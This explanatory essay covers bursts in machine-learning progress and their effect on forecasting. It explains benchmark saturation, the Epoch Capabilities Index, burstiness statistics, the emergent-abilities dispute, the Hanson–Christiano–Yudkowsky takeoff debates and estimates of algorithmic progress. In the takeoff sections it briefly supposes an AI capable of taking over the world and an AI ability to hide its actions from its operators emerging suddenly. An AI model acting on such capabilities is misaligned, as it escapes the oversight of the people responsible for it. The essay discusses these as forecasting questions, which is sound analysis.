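# Bursts of progress in machine learning research and what they mean for forecasting

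## What a burst is and how to measure one

A burst is a period in which a measure of AI progress rises much faster than its earlier trend. Systems may improve slowly for years and then, often after a new method appears, improve more in a few months than they had in all that time. The usual examples of such methods are the Transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most language models still use; self-supervised learning, in which a model trains on raw text or images without human labels; and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and which OpenAI introduced in September 2024.

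Bursts matter for forecasting because many AI forecasts extend a trend line. Forecasters who fit the line to a quiet period will expect advances too late, and those who fit it to a burst may expect them too early. But the definition of a burst depends on how progress is measured, and some bursts turn out to be products of the measure.

### What researchers measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare AI systems, and its state of the art is the best result so far. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, gathered results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing and sorted 1,079 curves of the state of the art over time by shape. Of these, 460 climbed steadily, 378 rose early and then stalled, and 241, a little over a fifth, stayed nearly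 flat and then shot up.

Two inputs drive such curves. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, separate the two with a simple equation:

capability = k · log(training compute) + b

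More compute moves a model up the line, and better methods raise b. The central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, but the plausible range ran from no improvement to fiftyfold, depending on which family of models was used to set k.

Single benchmarks make poor yardsticks for long trends because they wear out. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and the differences between them are no larger than chance would produce. Nearly half of the 60 they examined had reached that state. Ho and colleagues, most of them at the research group Epoch AI, got around this by placing models and benchmarks on one common scale. Each model m has a capability C, each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

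score(m, b) = S(α(C − D)), where S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

S is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted all the unknowns at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model needs a score on every benchmark, because models with scores on both an easy benchmark and a hard one put the two on the same scale.

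The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the continuously updated version of this scale. The formula uses only differences between C and D, and α can absorb any stretching, so two points on the scale can be chosen freely, as the Celsius scale does with the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When a model has several scores on one benchmark, for instance at different levels of thinking effort, the index uses the highest, as *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, points out. A single number can't show how a model's ability varies by field. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but on software engineering alone Astra trails by 164 to 167.

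The time horizon, which is easier to picture, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks and has models attempt the same ones. For each model, it then fits an S-curve of success against the logarithm of task length and takes the length at which the curve crosses 50% as the horizon. The two measures broadly agree, as Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

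### Four things people call a burst

A level jump is a one-off gain after which progress continues at the old rate, and it appears on a graph as a step. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate, and it appears as a bend in the line. The two can look identical for months but have very different consequences. Suppose an index rises 6 points a year and a milestone is 60 points away, or ten years at the current rate. A jump of 6 points brings the milestone forward by one year, while a doubling of the slope brings it forward by five.

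People also use "burst" for a cluster of results close in time. Ott and colleagues saw this in language processing, where large improvements bunched slightly around 2018 and 2019. A cluster is defined by the dates of results, so it is weak evidence about the overall pace of progress. Ten records in a month on ten unrelated benchmarks make a cluster even if progress has not sped up on any of them. Similarly, a company that splits one year's gain over eight releases instead of two will set more records without improving any faster.

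The last usage refers to the rapid multiplication of model variants after a release. After Meta released its LLaMA models in February 2023, outside developers began producing modified versions within weeks. This kind of growth doesn't necessarily advance the state of the art. That spring, university researchers released Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA-13B they had tuned for conversation. Epoch AI scores it at 94 on the ECI, against 100 for the original, with wide and overlapping margins of error. Vicuna was a better chatbot, but its ECI score does not show an advance in general capability.

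### Three ways to measure one

One way to measure a level jump is to divide the gap between the new result and the old trend's prediction for that date by the old trend's yearly rate. This gives the size of the jump in years of earlier progress, a unit the research group AI Impacts used to look for sudden leaps in the history of technology. In Epoch's figures, for example, the trend line for non-reasoning models was at 132.6 on 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released the reasoning model o1-mini, and was rising by about 6.4 points a year. o1-mini scored 136.6, which is 4 points above the trend, or roughly seven and a half months of earlier progress.

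That figure is less certain than it looks. The 90% interval around o1-mini's score runs from 133.0 to 138.0, so the jump could be worth anywhere from three weeks to ten months of progress. The unit is also sensitive to the rate in the denominator, so a modest gain can count as decades of progress in a field that had almost stopped.

Ott and colleagues instead divided each new gain by the total improvement from a benchmark's first result to its latest. This avoids the problem of a near-zero trend, but every later record reduces the measured size of earlier gains, so the size of a jump is known only in retrospect.

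For clusters, the usual tool comes from physics. Goh and Barabási (2008), in *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems*, wanted a common way to compare emails, earthquakes and heartbeats, all of which they treated as sequences of events separated by gaps. In the form that Kim and Jo (2016), in *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences*, credit to them, the burstiness coefficient is

B = (σ − μ)/(σ + μ)

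where μ is the mean of the gaps and σ their standard deviation. Imagine six breakthroughs over thirty months. If the gaps are 6, 6, 6, 6 and 6 months, σ is zero and B = (0 − 6)/(0 + 6) = −1, the value for perfect regularity. If they are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 26 months, the mean is still 6, but σ is now 10, and B = (10 − 6)/(10 + 6) = 0.25. Events that arrive at random, each independent of the last, have a standard deviation about equal to their mean gap and so give a B of about 0. The value approaches 1 only when the gaps are extremely uneven.

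A B of 0.25 is high for a record with only five gaps. Kim and Jo showed that a short record limits how high the coefficient can go. By their formulas, five gaps can give at most 0.33, and random arrivals with five gaps give about −0.1. They proposed a corrected version that runs from −1 to 1 whatever the number of events, with random arrivals at 0. On that scale the uneven record scores 0.76. The correction matters in machine learning because a list of major innovations might have only five or ten entries. In *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena*, by contrast, Karsai and Jo (2024) applied the original coefficient to a Wikipedia editor with 1.1 million edits and found a B of 0.91.

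B also doesn't depend on the order of the gaps. Moving the 26-month gap to the middle of the record would leave B unchanged, even though the history would then show two clusters of three events instead of a run of five followed by a single event. Karsai and Jo describe a remedy, which is to choose a time window, say two months, and count any run of events with no gap longer than that as one "bursty train". Neither method helps with the harder problem of deciding which papers or models count as events, and B doesn't account for how large each event was.

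A fitted breakpoint is the standard test for a change in slope. The analyst fits one straight line to the whole series, then two lines that meet at some date, trying different dates. The analyst keeps the bend only if it improves the fit by more than a penalty for the added complexity. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) includes a fit of this kind and another with two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Separate lines can represent a sudden jump in level, whereas lines that must meet cannot, so they can make a jump look like a period of faster growth. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress on their own, so one version of Epoch's data fills in daily values between record-setting models.

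Ho and colleagues tested how reliably their method detects breakpoints, using simulated data in which they knew whether progress had accelerated. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months. In simulations with no acceleration, it falsely reported one in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under the worst conditions. They recommend using it as an alarm that calls for further checks. On real scores, it placed a break in April 2024.

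### How the scale can create a burst

All three measures use the vertical axis as given, and most benchmark scores run from 0% to 100%. This limits how much further progress a benchmark can show once scores are near the top, as happened with FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, and Epoch suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. According to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

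The rise from 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months looks explosive on the percentage scale, but it can also be measured in log-odds. For a score s, expressed as a fraction, the log-odds are ln(s/(1 − s)), the inverse of the S-curve in the ECI formula. This turns 5% into about −2.9 and 97.6% into about 3.7. If ability had grown at a constant rate over those fourteen months, the log-odds would have risen by about 0.47 a month and the score would have followed an S-curve. The score changes at s(1 − s) times the rate of the log-odds, so it would have risen by a little over 2 percentage points a month at 5% and by about 12, five times as fast, at 50%, with the same underlying progress.

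Three intermediate results allow a rough comparison with that steady path: two from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and one from QbitAI's account.

| Date | Model | Score | Log-odds | Score on a steady path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | best at launch | about 5% | −2.9 | 5% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | −1.9 | 17% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | −0.5 | 68% |
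| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | 2.2 | 90% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 3.7 | 97.6% |

The steady path fits well except in March 2026, when the actual score was 30 points below it. The gap could reflect a real acceleration in the spring, flawed test problems, or both. According to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems in June and removed 7 more. If no model could earn credit on any of those 19, the highest possible score on the old version was about 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would correspond to about 61% on the other 31 problems. That is the largest correction consistent with the changelog, and it would close most of the gap.

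Near the top of the scale, a single problem can also change the log-odds substantially. Epoch keeps 41 of the remaining 43 problems private, and a score of 97.6% would correspond to 40 correct answers out of 41. One more miss would have lowered the log-odds from 3.7 to 3.0, and a perfect score would have made them infinite. Tier 4 alone therefore can't establish whether mathematical ability grew steadily, but it does show that a rise from 5% to nearly 100% in fourteen months could happen without any acceleration.

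Some of the flat-then-steep curves that Ott and colleagues counted may therefore be only the first half of an S-curve. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the best scores on 14 benchmarks rose throughout 2020–2025 but passed 90% at different times on different tests, so anyone following one test at a time would have seen a succession of bursts. Open-ended scales can also mislead. A time horizon that doubles every few months curves sharply upward on a linear graph, which is why Epoch takes its logarithm before looking for a break.

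### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers debated a version of this problem in 2022 and 2023, with model size instead of time on the horizontal axis. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models' results. On some tasks, models scored no better than guessing up to a certain size and then improved sharply.

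Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that these abilities might be a mirage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates their argument that all-or-nothing metrics such as exact match show sharp jumps while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. For example, suppose an answer has ten digits and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 0.1%, one that gets each right 80% of the time scores 11%, and one at 95% scores 60%.

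*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) accepts part of this argument but objects that some smooth metrics are smooth because they reward the wrong thing. One is the Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between a model's stated probabilities and the truth. On four-option questions, a model that always picks the same option with full confidence gets a Brier score of 1.5 on average. A model that gives every option 25% gets 0.75, which is a better score, although neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

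That paper proposes plotting abilities against pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text during its initial training. It finds that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a threshold, and that the threshold remains even with continuous metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, likewise lists tasks where the jump remains when the metric is changed, including modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites work by Lu and colleagues that instead attributes the supposed new abilities to a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and in-context learning, which is the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt.

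The mirage argument explains many of the jumps, though probably not all. Even when the underlying probabilities improve smoothly, the jump in the exact-match score is the change that matters to someone who needs all ten digits right, because they can't use a model that gets only eight.

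## The case that progress follows a steady trend

If the choice of scale can make steady progress look sudden, most apparent bursts may be artifacts of scale, with little change in the underlying trend. People who hold this view accept that breakthroughs happen, but argue that any one breakthrough is small next to everything else researchers improve in the same year, and that forecasters therefore do best by extending the long-run trend.

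### Small steps and competition

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, calls progress "lumpy" when much of it arrives in a few large pieces. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argues that most innovation consists of many little things, and that AI is probably no different. One of his examples is the locomotive. A graph of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800 isn't perfectly smooth, but the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. Big ideas also tend to need many small supporting ones before they work well, which spreads their benefits over time.

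Hanson also points to citations. Their distribution across papers looks much the same in every academic field, and he says the most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of the total. If AI advanced in unusually large steps, he would expect its citations to be unusually concentrated. This is weaker evidence than the locomotives, because researchers may cite the best papers in their field heavily whether those papers are slightly or vastly better than the rest. Citation patterns would then look alike across fields even if some fields advanced in much larger steps than others.

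Lumpiness matters for forecasts because it determines how much warning there is. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it could arrive in one step at any time, the chance is 1 in 200 every year. If it needs thousands of small steps, it will take about 200 years, perhaps 10% more or less, and the chance of it arriving next year is negligible. Hanson's 2019 estimate that human-level AI was at least a century away now looks much too long, but it was an estimate of how fast the field was moving and how far it had to go, and fast progress can still follow a smooth trend.

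Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion by thinking about competition. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that has almost as large an effect on the world. From this he predicted that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

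The argument depends on what people are trying to improve. When many teams compete on a measure, each has a reason to take any gain it can find, so large gains don't go unused for long. Suppose a company could spend a certain sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Christiano argues that a rival could almost certainly have spent half as much six months earlier to train an AI that would merely transform the world, and would have made enormous profits in the meantime.

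Christiano argues that measures nobody is trying to improve can still jump. He uses this to answer a common counterexample to steady progress, that humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees with fairly similar brains. Evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science or build cities, so that ability could appear abruptly. But AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to grow more steadily.

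Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects sudden leaps, debated the essay with Christiano in September 2021. Yudkowsky had cited AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, as a break in the trend. Christiano replied that such jumps happen when a large lab enters a field where a single programmer had held the record, and that even so, AlphaGo's jump amounted to only a few years of progress. In a later exchange with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he added that rapid progress in Go was possible because people had invested so little in it. Hanson also accepts that AlphaGo was a lump of progress, but considers it in line with the previous 70 years of computing.

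Christiano expects individual projects to leap forward when their teams learn a new trick, but not the state of the art, because the leading teams have already found the easy gains. In discussing the Wright brothers, he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much a small team's secrets can achieve. Christiano granted that the brothers knew things others didn't, but said it usually takes a lot of such knowledge to make something valuable.

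His prediction therefore requires that many teams be competing on the measure in question and that investment grow gradually. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if the field went from having spent $100 billion on research in its entire history to spending $1 trillion in a single year.

### Why many small advances make a smooth line

Some simple statistics show why the number of advances matters. Suppose a field makes n advances in a year. Each adds an amount m to some index on average, with a standard deviation of s, and none depends on the others. The expected progress for the year is nm. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the standard deviation of the year's progress is s√n. As a fraction of the expected progress, that is

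s√n / nm = (s/m) / √n

If the advances vary in size by about as much as their average size, s/m is 1 and the fraction is 1/√n. A year's progress then typically differs from the average by 50% if there are 4 advances a year, and by 10% if there are 100. An index that gains 6 points in an average year would typically gain between 3 and 9 points with 4 advances a year, and between 5.4 and 6.6 with 100.

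Shorter periods contain fewer advances and so vary more. A field with 100 advances a year has about eight a month, and that monthly number varies by 35%. Even a steady trend will include some fast months, so one good month is weak evidence that the trend has changed.

The result is sensitive to both assumptions. If a few advances are much larger than the rest, so that s is three times m, then 100 advances produce a variation of 30%, about the same as 11 advances of more similar size. This is why Hanson cares so much about lumpiness. Independence matters at least as much. With s equal to m, a correlation of just 0.1 between every pair of advances raises the variation from 10% to 33%, and adding more advances can't reduce it below about 32%. AI research has obvious sources of correlation, since a new generation of chips or a widely copied method helps many projects at once. A large number of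 researchers therefore doesn't guarantee a smooth trend, so it matters how often real trends have jumped.

### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is the broadest attempt to find out. It covers 38 technological trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to book production, and measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, as in the o1-mini example.

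The researchers called a jump large if it equalled at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if they judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. Ten events met both standards in at least one trend.

| Event | Measure | Approximate jump, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | 400 |
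| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Bridge span | over 100 |
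| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The measured size of a jump depends on the curve the researchers extended. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which fitted the earlier ships better.

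Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. This share is a rough upper bound. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, partly by offering a bounty for suggestions, so a random selection should contain fewer. However, the researchers looked at only a limited period for some trends and may have missed jumps outside it. Even in this sample, only 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps, and they accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress. That fits Hanson's claim that most progress comes from ordinary steps, although the average was 38% among trends with at least one such jump.

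*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) finds that several of the ten events involved a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour in 1903, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909, so if it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aeroplanes couldn't cross without stopping until 1919, when they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Sixteen years of gradual improvement in speed therefore appeared in the transatlantic record all at once. The missile involved a physical threshold, because a ballistic missile has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic.

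Two of the other events followed discoveries in basic physics. Chemists had taken about a thousand years to raise the power of explosives, weight for weight, from half to twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT and came from a project that cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The superconductor belonged to a new family of materials that superconducted at temperatures the accepted theory seemed to rule out.

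Jumps were also more common in single features of a product, such as size, than in measures closer to its overall value. The 16 single-feature trends averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, against 0.7 for the other 22. The *Great Eastern* was enormous, but it lost money for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

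This pattern supports Christiano's distinction between the things people are trying hard to improve and the things they aren't, although Grace leaves open whether more effort makes a trend smoother. Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for him, since governments spent heavily to get more powerful bombs. AI Impacts found no clear jump in their explosive power per dollar, but its cost data were poor. A follow-up by AI Impacts found that the first version of a new device is almost always terrible, which also fits Christiano's argument. The follow-up gives a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the patterns it describes is mostly wrong.

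Only two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was also only a few years ahead of the trend, though that trend was based on just two years of earlier results.

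But ten years is a very large threshold in a field that moves as fast as AI. Epoch's trend for non-reasoning models is 6.4 points a year on the ECI, so a ten-year jump would be 64 points, more than three times the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The study is evidence against enormous leaps, but it has little bearing on jumps of one or two years, which would be enough to make many AI forecasts wrong.

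One of Grace's observations also counts against the steady view. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump should consider faster progress more likely than before, instead of assuming that the old rate will return.

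### The size of record improvements in machine learning

The most direct evidence from machine learning itself is in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023). Erdil and Sevilla began with speedrunning, competing to finish video games as fast as possible, because it has long and reliable lists of records. They then applied a similar model to 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine learning benchmarks. The data end in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT and almost three years before OpenAI's first reasoning models.

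Erdil and Sevilla measured each improvement by the change in the log-odds of the error rate. If g is the size of the t-th improvement on a benchmark, their model is

log g = α + β · log t + ε

Here α sets the size of the first improvement, β determines how quickly later ones shrink, and ε is random variation. This is a power law because g is proportional to t raised to the power β. They estimated β at about −0.57, so the fourth improvement on a benchmark is typically 45% as large as the first, and the tenth 27%.

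The random part is large, with a standard deviation of about 1 on the logarithmic scale, so the range that holds 95% of improvements spans a factor of about 54. From this, Erdil and Sevilla estimated that about one improvement in fifty is ten times larger than recent ones. The true rate under the model is probably a little lower, because about 2% of its errors were at least a factor of 7.4, and errors of a factor of ten are rarer.

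At a rate of one exceptional gain in every fifty improvements, most benchmarks would never have one, since even the longest series had only 13 improvements. But there would be about 31 among all 1,552 improvements, so someone following the whole field would see one fairly often. News coverage concentrates on these gains, which may be part of why progress seems more sudden than it is on a typical benchmark.

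Erdil and Sevilla tested the model by holding back the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and trying to predict it. The average error was about 17%, compared with 24% for a forecast of no improvement. A version in which the improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, and Epoch AI's summary of the research, *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, acknowledges that the data don't establish a power law for machine learning.

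A more serious limitation for studying bursts is that t counts records, not months. Ten ordinary improvements would each fit the model equally well whether they arrived in one month or over three years. The once-in-fifty estimate applies to the size of single improvements and doesn't measure how fast they arrive.

The model also doesn't allow for lasting changes in the rate of progress. Erdil and Sevilla noticed that a few speedrunning series suddenly switched from slow progress to fast, but these trend breaks were too rare to model. Only a few of the 25 series had one, and none appeared to have two, even though each series contained at least 50 records. The benchmark series were far shorter, so breaks in them would have been even harder to detect. Evidence from this period therefore gives the steady view reasonable support on large single jumps, but hardly any on lasting changes in the rate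 of progress.

### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

The abilities that matter most might appear suddenly even if the overall trend is smooth. Imagine an index that averages 100 skills, each of which goes from absent to complete overnight, on random dates spread over ten years. The index would rise by about 10 points a year, and in most years by between 7 and 13. Someone trying to predict when AI could break into well-defended computer systems would learn very little from that average. Yudkowsky makes a related objection, that a small change in an AI system can have a very large effect once it crosses a threshold.

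Christiano replies that if an ability is valuable, companies will invest in it early and sell weak versions along the way. In 2021 he expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, with the size of each step depending mostly on when companies chose to release them. He also argued that if AI could go from harmless to world-ending without warning, products should sometimes go from nothing to $100 billion a year just as suddenly. Yudkowsky disagreed because he thought regulation and slow adoption would hold back the products but not the dangerous system.

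Some threshold effects are also predictable. Grace points out that anyone who had followed rocket speeds before 1957 could have seen that they were rising faster than aeroplane speeds. They could also have calculated how fast a missile must fly to cross the Atlantic, and so predicted a jump when rockets reached that speed. On this view, forecasters should track the gradual improvement behind an ability and work out the level at which the ability becomes useful.

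That is much harder for AI, because nobody can calculate in advance what index score a model would need to run a company, for example. The argument from competition also has a gap, because it covers only the abilities that developers are trying to improve. No company markets an AI for its ability to hide its actions from the people running it. If that ability emerges as a by-product of others, it could appear suddenly even by Christiano's own reasoning.

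## The case that a few large innovations set the pace

The opposing view is that a handful of ideas account for most of AI progress, and the many small improvements between them matter much less. If so, forecasts that extend the long-run trend hold only until the next large idea arrives. People argued about this for years with little data, but since late 2025 researchers have begun measuring how much individual ideas contributed to language models.

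### Yudkowsky, Byrnes and the missing idea

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued over the question in a series of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In a summary quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky predicted "a fast, local increase in capability", meaning that one system would become far smarter than anything else around within weeks or hours. He thought that general intelligence depends on a few deep insights, and that an AI built on them could improve itself. Hanson expected many small innovations instead.

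In 2017, Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games and surpassed its predecessors, as evidence that a few large innovations set the pace. Hanson replied that one large gain should no more change our estimate of how lumpy AI research is than one large earthquake should change our estimate of how earthquakes vary in size. Two in a row, he said, would be stronger evidence. Language models didn't settle the disagreement either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred small ways, which sounds like Hanson's view that progress comes from many small gains. Others answer that the Transformer is one simple idea and that most later progress came from more compute.

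In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), a more recent argument for an abrupt change, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends a scenario in which a small team with very little compute takes a system from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or months. He expects this to happen with a new kind of AI that learns more like the brain does, not with language models. The new kind wouldn't draw its abilities from huge collections of training data.

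In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes explains why progress from a large innovation would be sudden. He thinks people working on a machine learning problem soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, unless someone finds a fundamentally different approach. So if someone did find one, everyone else would not have a long period of refinement in which to adapt. The rival view is that thousands of person-years of useful refinements would still lie ahead.

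Christiano makes the natural objection that if a method were worth a fortune, someone would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. His counterexamples include wheeled suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which people could have made many years earlier. But neither had attracted anything like the money and talent that now go into AI, so they are weak evidence that a large idea in AI could go undiscovered.

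*New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) questions how different a new paradigm would need to be from current methods. It traces language models back through the Transformer (2017), modern deep learning (about 2010) and neural networks (the 1950s), and argues that human-level AI will very likely still use neural networks and probably deep learning. If the next method still uses both, existing companies could reuse much of their hardware and expertise, and a small outside team would have less of an advantage.

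### Measuring what each idea contributed

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that better methods had made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient in nine years. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the steady stream of small inventions that might explain this gain and did not find enough of them.

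Gundlach and colleagues measure an innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to match the benefit of the better method. Earlier work usually treated this gain as a single number. They define it as a function f(C), where a model trained with the old method and compute C performs as well as one trained with the new method and compute C/f(C). If f(C) is 3 at every scale, the new method always needs a third of the compute. If f(C) rises with C, the innovation is scale-dependent, and a small experiment will understate its value at large scale.

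The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time to measure its effect. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A newer activation function, the simple operation applied inside each layer, gave a 1.17× gain. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44×, and a change in how the network keeps its internal values in range gave 1.87×. Different schedules for adjusting the learning rate made less than 5% difference.

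These gains also overlapped. The separate estimates, including the one for moving from the older LSTM (long short-term memory) network to the Transformer, multiply to 21.7×, but the measured total was 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might perform worse there than in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it, so the swap would exaggerate how much the modern engine contributes.

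Even with generous allowances for improvements they didn't test, such as 3× for better datasets, they could account for only about 76× at this scale. That left a factor of 290 unexplained.

So they trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size on the same web text and tracked the loss. They fitted each set of results with

loss = 1.9 + A · C^(−α)

where 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α determines how quickly extra compute reduces the rest. It was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers. A Transformer with several components changed back to early designs scored 0.089, so the later refinements had barely affected the exponent. The change of architecture had.

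A small difference in exponents produces a large difference in compute. If the Transformer uses compute T = C/f(C), setting the two fitted losses equal shows that its advantage grows in proportion to T^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about T^0.39. Each tenfold increase in T multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9× at a loss of 5.3, which a Transformer reaches with about 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 29× at a lower loss. Extrapolating to the compute of 2017 gives about 77×.

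### Two ideas and 88% of the gain

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate further, to the 1.3 × 10^22 operations of a leading training run in 2023, and account for a total gain of about 3,360×. Because separate gains multiply, each gain's share of the total has to be calculated on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of gain | Factor | Base-10 logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from LSTMs to Transformers | 352× | 2.55 | 72% |
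| "Chinchilla" rebalancing | 3.7× | 0.57 | 16% |
| All other innovations counted | 2.6× | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two logarithms add up to 3.12, and 3.12/3.53 is 88%.

The Chinchilla rebalancing corrected a mistake about how to divide training compute between model size and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Under their rule, ten times the compute meant a model about 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, a DeepMind team that trained a model called Chinchilla found that model size and data should grow at similar rates. In the version that Gundlach and colleagues use, ten times the compute means a model about 2.8 times as large and about 3.5 times as much data.

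They calculated this gain from the Chinchilla team's formula for loss, without running new experiments. By that formula, correcting the older rule yields a gain of about 1.2× at 10^20 operations, 3.7× at the 2023 budget, and about 18× at 10^24. This helps explain why the mistake lasted two years. As Byrnes points out, it mattered little until training runs became very large, and finding it meant paying for many large runs.

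### How one discovery can produce a smooth curve

A scale-dependent innovation is introduced once, but its benefit grows gradually as compute increases. If nobody had improved on the modern Transformer while training compute rose 3.5-fold every year, its measured advantage over the LSTM would still have grown by a factor of 3.5^0.39 each year, or 63%. On a graph of algorithmic progress, this growth would look like a steady flow of new ideas.

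This weakens one of the main arguments for the steady view. One large advance combined with steady growth in compute can produce the same smooth trend as many small ones, and we can't tell from the curve alone which happened. The difference would matter in practice if compute stopped growing, because small inventions could continue but the Transformer would stop yielding further gains.

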